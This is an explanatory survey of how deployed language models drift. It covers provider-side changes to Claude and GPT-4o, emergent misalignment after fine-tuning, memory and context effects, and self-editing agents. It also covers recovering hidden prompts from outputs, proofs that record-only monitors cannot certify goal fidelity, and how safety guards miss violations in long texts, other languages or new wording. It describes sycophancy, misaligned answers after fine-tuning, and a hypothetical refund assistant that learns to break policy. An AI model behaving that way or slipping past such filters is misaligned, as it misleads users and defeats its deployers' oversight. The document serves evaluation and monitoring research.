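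Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium so that the model would spend less time reasoning before it acted. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits with medium effort. The company told users about the change and how to reverse it, but most kept the new default.

Another change was meant to save computation by clearing the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every turn afterwards and kept only the latest block. The agent continued to edit files and call tools without any record of why it had chosen to do so. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions.

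The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. The complaints led engineers to remove lines of the prompt one by one and run a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

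At least one user measured a change from outside. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The post-mortem did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she found closely matched those it described. She could make the comparison because she had session logs from before and after the shift.

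The table shows how long each of these changes lasted and what exposed it.

| Change | In effect | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's new weights | 24 to 28 April 2025, then about a day to restore the old ones | Early usage and user feedback |
| Reward that favoured creature words | First clear signs in November 2025; personality retired in March 2026 | Complaints about an overfamiliar tone, and a researcher's hunch |
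| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025, and up to two weeks longer on some platforms | User reports |
| Wrong characters in Claude's replies | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | The investigation that user reports prompted |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Late August to 4 September 2025 for one model, 12 September for another | The same investigation, then further user reports |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | User complaints |
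| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | User reports, then more than a week to find the cause |
| Length limits in the prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Broader tests during an investigation of complaints |

Only the last of these was found through a formal test, which Anthropic ran because users were already complaining. Relying on complaints works poorly for output constraints. Users complain when a coding tool starts losing earlier context, but a customer who gets a refund she isn't owed has no reason to report it.

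### Fine-tuning by customers

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can change the model's behaviour on subjects far from those examples. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, it gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

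Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known result rested on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20 per cent on those questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead wrote 240 unfinished sentences and used them to compare models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and hunt the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

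The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of twelve open models. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90 per cent of the skill the model was meant to learn. OpenAI does not let customers stop GPT-4o's training early, so the researchers trained it at a much lower learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

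Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect than training on insecure code. All twelve models trained on the medical advice became misaligned by the researchers' measure, and early stopping could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. Overlap in subject matter explains part of the difference, since a model trained to give patients dangerous advice will naturally do badly on questions about safety and harm.

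Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to exclude such overlap. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested every result on questions from outside the training subject. Their 3,202 test items covered eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If *b* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *a* the rate afterwards, then

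shift = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For example, a rise in the misbehaviour rate from 10 to 55 per cent gives a shift of 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code only above 200 billion parameters. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the largest model in the newer comparison had 70 billion. Still, some small models shifted considerably, probably because most of the datasets were not code and the test questions targeted particular behaviours. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general capability, so part of its high score may reflect its reduced capability.

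The choice of questions affected what the tests could detect. On the eight original questions, models trained on insecure code scored zero on average, although they had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. A deployer who used only those questions would have concluded that nothing had changed.

These experiments used deliberately bad data. A retailer would more likely fine-tune on its own customer conversations, and the results for that case are more reassuring. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. Harmless data can still cause problems, though, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5 per cent in one class of models. A bigger concern is probably what the model learns about the retailer's policies. If many employees in the old conversations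 make exceptions to the thirty-day rule, the model will learn to do the same.

Some of the spread of misalignment to other subjects appears predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer of each model, and the harmfulness scores come from a language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with a human's. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into programming exercises, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

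*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds evidence that superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the datasets differed in response length. With the lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

Repairs can also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations used in production. The mitigations reduced misalignment, but the remaining misalignment appeared in response to particular cues in the prompt, some of them harmless. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass its tests and still misbehave when a customer's prompt happened to contain such a cue.

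### Longer contexts and stored memory

The refund assistant's behaviour can change during a conversation even if its weights don't, because the text sent with each call keeps growing. The thirty-day rule might be one sentence of that text, and after forty messages the rest is mostly the customer's pleas, order records and the assistant's own apologies. Earlier replies also serve as examples, so one overly generous answer can make the next more likely. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the application has to cut or summarise part of it, and an early instruction may disappear.

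An experiment by Afonin and colleagues, which Schreiber and Goldstein summarise, shows that context alone can change a model's behaviour on subjects the context doesn't cover. The researchers put harmful examples in the prompt without training the model. Examples from medicine and security led to misaligned answers on other subjects in 2 to 17 per cent of cases, while insecure code had no such effect. Because the researchers chose the examples to be harmful, the experiment does not estimate the effect of an ordinary long conversation with a frustrated customer.

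The bug in Claude Code shows what can happen when a model loses context. As the software discarded more of the model's earlier reasoning, users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. To them, this would have looked like an agent getting worse over a long session. The cause was a specific software release, and more careful original instructions would not have prevented it.

Stored memory can have a similar effect across conversations. If the employee's note about a late refund enters every later prompt for that customer, that exception can start to look like normal practice. OpenAI reported that memory worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

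Memory also makes the baseline harder to choose. The retailer probably tested its filter on an assistant with an empty or artificial memory, but after release the assistant may have two years of notes on a regular customer. Realistic notes are difficult to invent before release because they record events that depend on one another. For example, a customer complains, the assistant makes a concession, the customer refers to it next time, and the assistant saves that too.

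### A simulated onset of drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) measures gradual change in systems of several cooperating agents. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and was more common in financial analysis than in office automation. But Rath simulated the 847 workflows, modelling the agents on the behaviour of GPT-4 and several Claude models, and the simulation also determined which answers counted as correct.

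Rath measured drift with an Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30*R* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*C* + 0.20*B*

Here *R* stands for the consistency of responses, *T* for patterns of tool use, *C* for coordination between agents and *B* for behavioural boundaries, such as stable reply length and few human interventions. Each is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the index covers a moving window of 50 interactions. Drift counts as detectable once the index falls below 0.85.

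The onset depends heavily on these choices. The first window that does not overlap with the baseline ends at interaction 70, so a median onset of 73 is almost as early as the index could detect drift from new behaviour alone. The index also fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first hundred. Rath's untreated comparison group began at 0.94, and a decline at that rate reaches 0.85 after about 56 interactions. An early onset therefore follows from the rate of decline in the simulation. The paper does not print the parameters that produced this rate, but Rath offers them on request.

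The reported consequences have a similar problem. Workflows with a low index needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones. But the rate of human intervention is one of the twelve measures in the index, so workflows with more interventions will tend to have a lower index by construction. The statistical tests in the paper show that simulated groups differed from each other, but provide no evidence about agents in use.

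Rath calls the work "simulation-based" in the abstract, but writes in the list of limitations that the data "derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of 18 months. Someone who read only the limitations could reasonably mistake these results, including the 73 interactions, for field data.

The simulation can still suggest what to record, such as which tools an agent calls, in what order, and how often a person has to step in. It also tested a remedy: repeating examples from the baseline period in the prompt reduced simulated drift by 70 per cent. Only tests on real agents would show whether these measurements or the remedy are useful. The retailer could give its assistant the same refund cases with short and long histories, keep the weights and system prompt fixed, and count the violations in each group.

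### Agents that change themselves

Some agents can edit their own instructions, notes or tools, which can make a temporary adjustment permanent. Suppose the refund assistant keeps a file of tips and, after one angry conversation, adds that customers calm down when it offers money early. Every later conversation starts from that tip. If several copies of the assistant share the file, the bad tip affects all of them.

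As long as the lessons are stored as text, the retailer can read the file, compare it with last month's version and restore the old one. A system that learned by changing its weights during use would leave no such file. It could also move further from the model the provider tested, unless something limited the size of the updates.

A provider can choose and clean its training data before release, but an agent that keeps learning on the job learns from whatever is rewarded there. If a retailer scored its assistant on how quickly complaints ended, for example, the assistant would learn to pay customers who complain.

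At OpenAI, data from the use of models has already affected the weights of later ones. Users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and model-written replies contributed to GPT-5.5's references to goblins. In both cases people at the company decided when to train and had a finished model to test before release, though the company still released the sycophantic version. With continuous learning there would be no single finished version to test, so testing would have to continue as long as the learning did.

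### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for changes that providers make to weights, prompts, settings and serving software. These changes happened in products with many users, the companies identified specific causes, and engineers could undo the change in most cases. However, the post-mortems mostly describe lower quality or an unwanted tone, and do not include counts of replies that broke a policy or got past a filter.

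Customer fine-tuning ranks next. Controlled experiments on many models have reproduced the main effect, but its size varies too much with the model, data and questions for a single rate to be useful to a deployer. Context follows, since deliberately chosen examples can change a model's answers without any training. OpenAI's remark linking stored memory to some cases of sycophancy is a reason to test for the effect, but little more. It is easy to describe how a self-editing agent could go wrong, but such descriptions don't show how often it would. Rath's figure of 73 interactions ranks last because it is a property of the simulation.

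Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks shifted least, and no model's average shift exceeded 0.176. Gemma-4-31B was nearly stable on most behaviours but shifted by 0.425 on deception, which had been common before fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on anything, and its overall rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. This may be partly because the training method adjusted the attention parts of the network in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, so another method might have changed it more.

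## What outputs reveal about hidden conditions

If the provider changes the weights, the serving settings or its hidden instructions, the retailer may be able to learn of the change only through its effect on the replies. Similarly, an engineer might have to infer the temperature inside a furnace from readings on its outer wall. Control theory, the study of how to steer such systems, has a precise test for whether the outside readings are enough to determine the conditions inside.

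### The test from control theory

A system is observable if no two internal states would produce the same outputs. The observer usually knows the inputs too, so the question in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) is whether someone who watches inputs and outputs for a finite time can determine the initial internal state.

Observability depends on the questions put to a system as well as on the system itself. Suppose the refund assistant has one hidden setting, either strict or lenient, that never changes. The strict setting allows refunds for thirty days and the lenient one for sixty. Under either setting, the assistant refunds a ten-day-old order and refuses to refund a seventy-day-old one. An observer could read any number of these replies without learning the setting, but could learn it by asking about a forty-day-old order.

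For systems that follow linear equations, algebra can replace this kind of trial. Take an account with a balance *b* and a fixed monthly change *c*, where the observer sees only the balance *y*:

*b*(*t*+1) = *b*(*t*) + *c*, *y*(*t*) = *b*(*t*)

Two monthly readings are enough to find *c*, because *c* is the difference between them. If *c* never affected the balance, every reading would be the same and any value of *c* would fit. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) describes a test by the mathematician Rudolf Kalman that covers all such cases. Each reading is written as a combination of the *n* hidden starting values, and the coefficients of the first *n* readings form the rows of a matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has full rank, meaning that no reading repeats or combines the others. For the account, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1),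 so the rank is 2. If *c* had no effect, both rows would be (1, 0) and the rank would be 1.

This shortcut does not apply to language models, because they are not linear and their output consists of discrete tokens. An investigator has to check which possible hidden states produce the same text.

### A language model with and without a hidden prompt

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, applied the idea of observability to language models. The "feelings" of the title are internal states that leave no trace in the output, and the researchers make no claim that the models are sentient. They describe a model that writes one token at a time with three equations:

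*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = φ(*x*(*t*))

*u*(*t*) = π(*y*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the text in the context window at step *t*. The model φ turns this text into internal values *y*(*t*), and the rule π uses them to pick the next token, *u*(*t*). The matrices *A* and *b* only drop the oldest token, shift the others one place and add the new token at the end.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if φ and π are deterministic, an observer of the text can reconstruct the last *t* tokens of the window after *t* steps, and the whole window once the output has filled it. For example, if a three-word window starts as "may I return" and the model answers "yes you can", the window becomes "I return yes", then "return yes you", and then "yes you can". An observer who has read only the answer then knows the whole window.

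Control theorists call such a system reconstructible because an observer can work out its current state. Observability concerns the starting state, which an observer also knows if they wrote the entire prompt. Replies rarely fill a modern context window, so in practice knowing the prompt matters more than waiting for the window to fill. Anyone who has the weights and knows the window's contents can calculate the model's internal values.

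The guarantee can fail if a model feeds vectors of numbers back to itself instead of words. Liu and colleagues prove this with an artificial model whose output stays the same whatever its starting state, so the output does not reveal that state. The proof does not show how often this would happen in a model trained for ordinary use.

A hidden system prompt causes a more familiar problem, because it stays in the window while the visible text moves past it. Liu and colleagues represent it with an extra slot, *x*₀, that the user cannot see:

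*x*₀(*t*+1) = *h*(*x*₀(*t*)) + *g*(*y*(*t*)), *x*₀(0) = *s*

The slot starts with the hidden prompt *s*. The functions *h* and *g* determine whether it stays fixed or works as a memory, updated from its old content and the model's latest internal values. For a user's prompt *p* and an output text *u*, the researchers define the set of indistinguishable trajectories:

*I*(*u* | *p*) = all internal trajectories *y* that are possible with prompt *p* and for which π(*y*) = *u*

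A reader can work out from an output what happened inside the model only if just one hidden condition could have produced that text. If several could have, even the most skilled reader cannot tell from the text which one did.

The researchers measured these sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, using sentences from a collection of film reviews as user prompts. They tried four kinds of hidden condition and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The table gives the share of trajectories in the largest indistinguishable set.

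| What the user does not know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A word placed before the user's text | About 35% | About 20% |
| A vector placed there, made by averaging ten random tokens | About 70% | About 15% |
| How many likely tokens the model stores from its last step | About 80% | About 30% |
| How many it stores in a memory that fades gradually | More than one trajectory | More than one trajectory |

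For hidden words, 35 per cent means that about 35 of the 100 words tried led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text. Some of the other 65 may have formed smaller groups that also produced identical text. For one-step memory, 80 per cent means about 16 of 20 possible memory sizes.

A well-chosen input can reveal much more than a film review. Liu and colleagues searched for the user input that best separated 1,000 hidden words in GPT-2, and the largest group of words that could not be told apart fell to about 1 per cent, or ten words. But the search needed the model's weights, and it found a vector that a user could not type into a chat window. The search also helped much less with the two kinds of memory. It is still not known whether a better input could separate all the words.

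These percentages do not carry over to the refund assistant. Both models are small and old, and each hidden prompt was a single token, often unrelated to the user's text. A real system prompt contains many instructions written to change the replies, so it should be easier to detect. The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, and their observer saw only the resulting text. Still, two hidden conditions that have produced the same replies so far may later produce different ones. Liu and colleagues constructed hidden prompts whose output matched that of an ordinary prompt for a while, then diverged.

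### Where the information goes

Later work indicates that the information disappears after the model computes its internal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states in a standard language model. "Almost surely" means that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing weights that allow an exception. The researchers found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's internal values, provided it has the values for every token.

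According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the conditions of this proof. The 35 hidden words that produced identical text therefore almost certainly produced different internal states, and the software discarded the difference when it reduced each state to one visible token. The proof does not cover quantization, which could in principle make two states identical.

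A language model uses its internal state to compute probabilities for all possible next tokens, then uses those probabilities to choose the visible token. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that these probabilities contain nearly all the information in the model's final internal state. They trained a second model to recover hidden prompts from the probabilities at many successive steps. For programming requests to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 60 per cent of prompts word for word, while the best earlier method, which worked from output text, recovered 17 per cent. The rate was 13 per cent for a set of conversational prompts, and about 22 per cent for programming requests to the newer Llama 3 Instruct. To use this method, a deployer needs a provider that discloses the probabilities, and has to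 train the second model on a very large number of examples.

Recovering a model's input from its outputs is hard even with access to the weights. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) searched for the input that would reproduce a given set of token scores. Using the weights and the scores, their method recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens, much shorter than a typical system prompt. They add that no existing method reliably recovers inputs from output text or scores alone.

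An observer who sees only text can make up for some of the lost information by collecting many replies. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, instead of always picking the likeliest, the frequencies of different replies gradually reveal those probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, turned this into a formal argument. They score a candidate prompt *s* by how poorly it predicts the replies, and on average

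score of *s* = constant + divergence between the replies under *s* and under the true prompt

The divergence is zero only if each reply is equally likely under both prompts. Building on the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, Hu and colleagues argue that this almost never happens with two different prompts. With unlimited samples, the true prompt would therefore have the lowest score.

Researchers tested whether a model's outputs can reveal its hidden prompt, using a model whose system prompt told it to love a particular animal. The model gave 10,000 replies to requests to continue a series of numbers, a task unrelated to animals. The researchers then used the model's weights to search for the prompt that best explained the numbers, and 18 of 20 searches returned a prompt that named the animal. An optimiser built on the language model GPT-5.4-mini, which was given examples of the data and the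 scores of earlier guesses, named the animal in none of 20 searches.

This result is compatible with the indistinguishable sets in GPT-2, because the observer had far more information. But it requires the model's weights and a hidden prompt that stays the same for thousands of replies. The search was also much less reliable when the researchers created the preference by directly altering the model's internal activity. A change to the weights or serving software might likewise have no equivalent in words, so even the best-fitting prompt could describe it badly.

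### Conditions that rarely occur in testing

All these methods assume that the hidden condition affects the replies the observer collects. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers conditions that are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather. Suppose the condition occurs in a share ε of tests and a share δ of live cases, and that it raises the violation rate by *L*. After *m* random tests, any estimate of the live violation rate can have an expected error of at least

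(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose an outside auditor tests the refund assistant 1,000 times. Notes about past exceptions appear in one live conversation in ten but only one test in 10,000, so the auditor has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing one. If the assistant might either always handle these notes correctly or always break policy when they appear, the formula gives an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one note.

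This is a worst-case result and does not show how common such conditions are. If the retailer mentioned the notes, the auditor could also avoid the problem by writing test conversations that contain them. Adjusting the questions based on earlier replies helps much less when those replies contain no clue about what to look for. Srivastava also calculates how many samples are enough for an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals. But that evaluator can also draw samples from live use, so the advantage does not come only from seeing inside the model.

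### What a provider can recompute

A provider that logs the full text of every call can read a hidden prompt in its log rather than infer it. If it also keeps the weights, it can run the logged text through the model again and record the internal state at every step.

The recomputed values may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the hardware handles together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of a large model, even with greedy decoding. The provider can avoid much of this variation by feeding in the logged reply instead of generating a new one. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with the original random seed, more than 98 per cent of the logged tokens matched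 the reference copy's choices.

Token scores are hard to reproduce exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores from step-by-step generation with those from processing the same text in one pass. With the serving program vLLM in its default mode, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B were identical in only 53 of 384 comparisons. A mode designed to reduce such differences gave identical scores in all 384, but for another model, Gemma 3 4B, one of that mode's two settings gave identical scores in only five comparisons. The researchers' own serving program matched every time, but it guarantees identical scores only for the same weights, configuration, prompt and sampler state, so a provider that wants exact recomputation has to record all of these.

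Small rounding differences will rarely matter to someone investigating why the assistant promised a refund. A serving fault matters more, because a replay on a healthy server shows what the model should have done rather than what the customer received. A large mismatch between the replay and the customer's response would be useful evidence of the fault.

The provider can obtain thousands of internal values for every token, but it still has to interpret them, because none comes with a label such as "believes this customer deserves an exception". Activation probes can label some of them. Deployers of closed models and most outside auditors lack the weights, so better interpretation methods would be of little use to them without more access. A retailer that ran an open model on its own servers would be in the provider's position if it kept adequate logs.

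### One record, two possible worlds

Even a complete record of a model's internal states may not show whether the system did what its owner wanted. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues this about goal drift, a gap between the goal a system is in effect pursuing and the goal set by the person or institution in charge. The gap may exist from the start, so goal drift does not require a change from a baseline.

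In one example, a coding agent has to update service *a*, which it can reach only through an alias, a name that stands for a service's real address. The alias leads to service *a* in one run and service *b* in another. The agent's program, its inputs and every response it receives are identical in both runs. A monitor that reads only the agent's record must therefore give both runs the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong.

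In symbols, let σ be the shared record, and let *E* and *E*′ be the two environments. A monitor *M* that certifies perfectly would need

*M*(σ) = "no drift" because of *E*, and *M*(σ) = "drift" because of *E*′

When two situations produce the same record but require different answers, no function of that record can get both right, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The same logic applies to observability, where different internal states in GPT-2 produced the same visible text. Here the internal states are also the same, and only the outside world differs.

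For example, suppose the order record says that a parcel arrived twenty days ago, and the refund assistant pays the refund. If a warehouse worker mistyped the date and the parcel really arrived forty days ago, the payment breaks the thirty-day rule, but the assistant's record is the same as it would be if the date were correct.

The argument works only if such a pair of runs is possible, and Li and colleagues accept that someone has to show this for each deployment. Showing it is easy when a system relies on facts it cannot verify. The argument fails when the record contains everything needed for the verdict, as with a limit on how many payments the assistant may issue. The proof needs only one such pair, however rare. If the warehouse mistypes one date in 10,000, a monitor that trusts the dates will seldom be wrong for that reason. The proof rules out only certification with no misses and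 no false alarms, which a classifier filter does not offer anyway.

The argument also assumes that the monitor reads only the system's record. Many monitors could also consult outside sources, for example by looking up a delivery in the courier's database. The proof is therefore a reason to connect monitors to such sources, but it does not show that a person must do the checking. Li and colleagues agree that organisations can automate validated checks. Their claim that human judgement is indispensable rests on a different premise, that people or institutions must authorise the goals of systems meant to serve them. A reader could accept the proof and still dispute that premise.

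Extra information settles the verdict only if all possible runs with the same record and the same extra information require the same verdict. For the coding agent, an authenticated identity for the service behind the alias would be enough. For the refund, a copy of the warehouse's entry would repeat the same mistake, but an accurate, separate scan by the courier would expose it. If the doubt concerns the refund period, the retailer needs its currently approved policy. It could also check a random sample of refunds against courier scans to estimate how often its order records mislead the assistant.

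Li and colleagues separately prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. This limit matters little for a refund conversation because the conversation ends. For the deterministic systems in the proof, a simulation can determine whether the system keeps its goal over any fixed number of steps.

They also calculate how many steps an agent may take between outside checks. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* steps are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep this figure at or above a target τ, the longest permitted stretch is

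*L*\* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

If *p* is 0.95, an agent can take 13 steps between checks with a target of 0.5, but only two with a target of 0.9. To use the formula, the retailer would have to measure *p* by comparing the agent's steps with an outside reference, and measure it again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

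## How changing conditions weaken a filter

The number of violations that get past a filter depends on how many occur as well as on how many it catches. If *N* is the number of replies, *p* the share that break the policy and *D* the detection rate, then

leaks = *N* × *p* × (1 − *D*)

With the refund assistant's original figures, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or five leaks a month.

Drift can raise *p*, for example when the provider installs a model that is more generous to customers, and it can lower *D*, as when the assistant starts to word its promises differently. One new model may well do both. When a filter starts out good, a small fall in *D* can sharply increase leaks. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent doubles them, because the filter then misses 10 per cent of violations instead of 5.

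### Why the log can stay the same

Suppose that some months later 200 of the assistant's replies break the policy each month, and the filter catches only 47.5 per cent of them. It still wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of acceptable replies.

| Per month | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 47.5% |
| Violations blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Acceptable replies blocked | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
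| Total in the filter's log | about 1,095 | about 1,095 |
| Violations that reach customers | 5 | 105 |

Leaks have risen 21-fold because violations have doubled and the share missed has risen 10.5-fold, from 5 to 52.5 per cent. Yet the log looks the same, even to an employee who reads every blocked reply and counts the real violations. That count is *N* × *p* × *D*, so it reveals only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate. If the assistant broke the policy 950 times and the filter caught a tenth of these replies, the count would again be 95, and 855 violations would get through. The exact match in these examples is artificial, but chance alone moves a monthly total of this size by about 30, so an approximate match would hide the change too.

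The retailer has to check replies that the filter passed to separate the two rates. If people label a random sample of these replies, the share of violations gives an estimate of the leaks, and the detection rate is then 95 / (95 + 105). But only about one passed reply in 9,500 is a violation even in the bad month, so the retailer would have to label about 28,500 replies for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

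Sampling where violations are likely can find more of them. Suppose 10,000 of the passed replies went to customers whose parcels arrived more than thirty days ago, and these replies include all the violations. A random sample of 300 from this group would contain about three violations in the bad month and usually none in the good one. A model that predicts the filter's errors could also help choose which replies to label. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on datasets absent from their training. The most consistent kind was 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a guard was right than a baseline that always trusted the guard. The benefit was generally smaller for better guards.

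An easier test is to run a stored set of known violations through the filter. This measures *D* directly, but only for the kinds of violation in the set. If the assistant breaks the policy in a new way, the filter may miss it and still catch 95 per cent of the old examples.

### Violations in new forms

A classifier trained on promises of "your money back" may pass an offer of a voucher for the full price, even though the retailer's policy forbids both after thirty days. Hate speech filters have long had this problem because slang and targets change. Most of the language models tested in *Hatevolution* (2025) got worse at recognising hateful posts between 2017 and 2022 and better at recognising harmless ones. Their overall accuracy could therefore look steady while they missed more hateful posts. Training on extra adversarial examples did not make one family of models more robust to change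 over time.

Ordinary validation may not show that a filter will weaken when conditions change. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a research competition, describes a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data resembling its training data but 0.448 on the competition's test set. The team raised the score to 0.640 by asking whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused it. These questions are narrower than whether a text is safe, and their answers probably depend less on the text's style.

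Filters may also receive text in languages that their training data lacks. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards, which are models that serve as filters. Language models turned questions written by experts in six African countries into policies and into dialogues that obeyed or broke those policies. Translation software then produced versions in ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for six of the guards.

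| Guard | All in English | African-language dialogue, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, lost no accuracy, but several other guards were still more accurate than it after their losses. Some of the decline may come from the translations, since native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages and the researchers used an automatic quality score for the rest. F1 scores also do not show how much of the change is in *D*.

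*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, so a deployer cannot assume that a less common language is always the weak point. The paper measured the models' own refusals, which affect *p* rather than *D*.

### Longer conversations and added documents

Developers train and test most guards on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guards, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, on short harmful or harmless passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the share of harmful passages that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while the share of harmless texts they passed fell by only 1.3 points. This is close to the retailer's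 case, in which detection halves and false positives barely change.

Individual guards varied widely around the averages. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86 per cent to almost zero, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B's fell from 84 to 69 per cent. As length increased, some guards wrongly flagged far fewer harmless texts, while others appeared to flag many more, partly because the researchers counted unreadable answers as errors.

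To test whether length itself lowered detection, Chen and colleagues filled other texts with copies of the same harmful passage. Detection fell from 85 to 68 per cent in these texts, but from 76 to 25 per cent when Wikipedia text surrounded a single copy. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by harmless text. In six of the guards, the share of attention on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

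One remedy for dilution is to cut a long text into chunks and score each one. With chunk settings suited to the length of the text, this improved the average result of the six guards by 22 per cent without retraining. But each chunk gives the filter another chance to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless chunks, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1.6 per cent of harmless conversations with 16 chunks. Real conversations also differ from a passage inserted into an encyclopedia, because an earlier message may explain or excuse a later one.

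Even a little added text, such as a retrieved document, can change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia extracts. The extracts reversed 10.9 per cent of the judgements on average, and 72 per cent of these reversals went from right to wrong. For guards that judged replies instead of requests, the extracts reversed 8.4 per cent of judgements. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 of these reversals, 64 per cent were for the worse. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt that explained the added context helped much.

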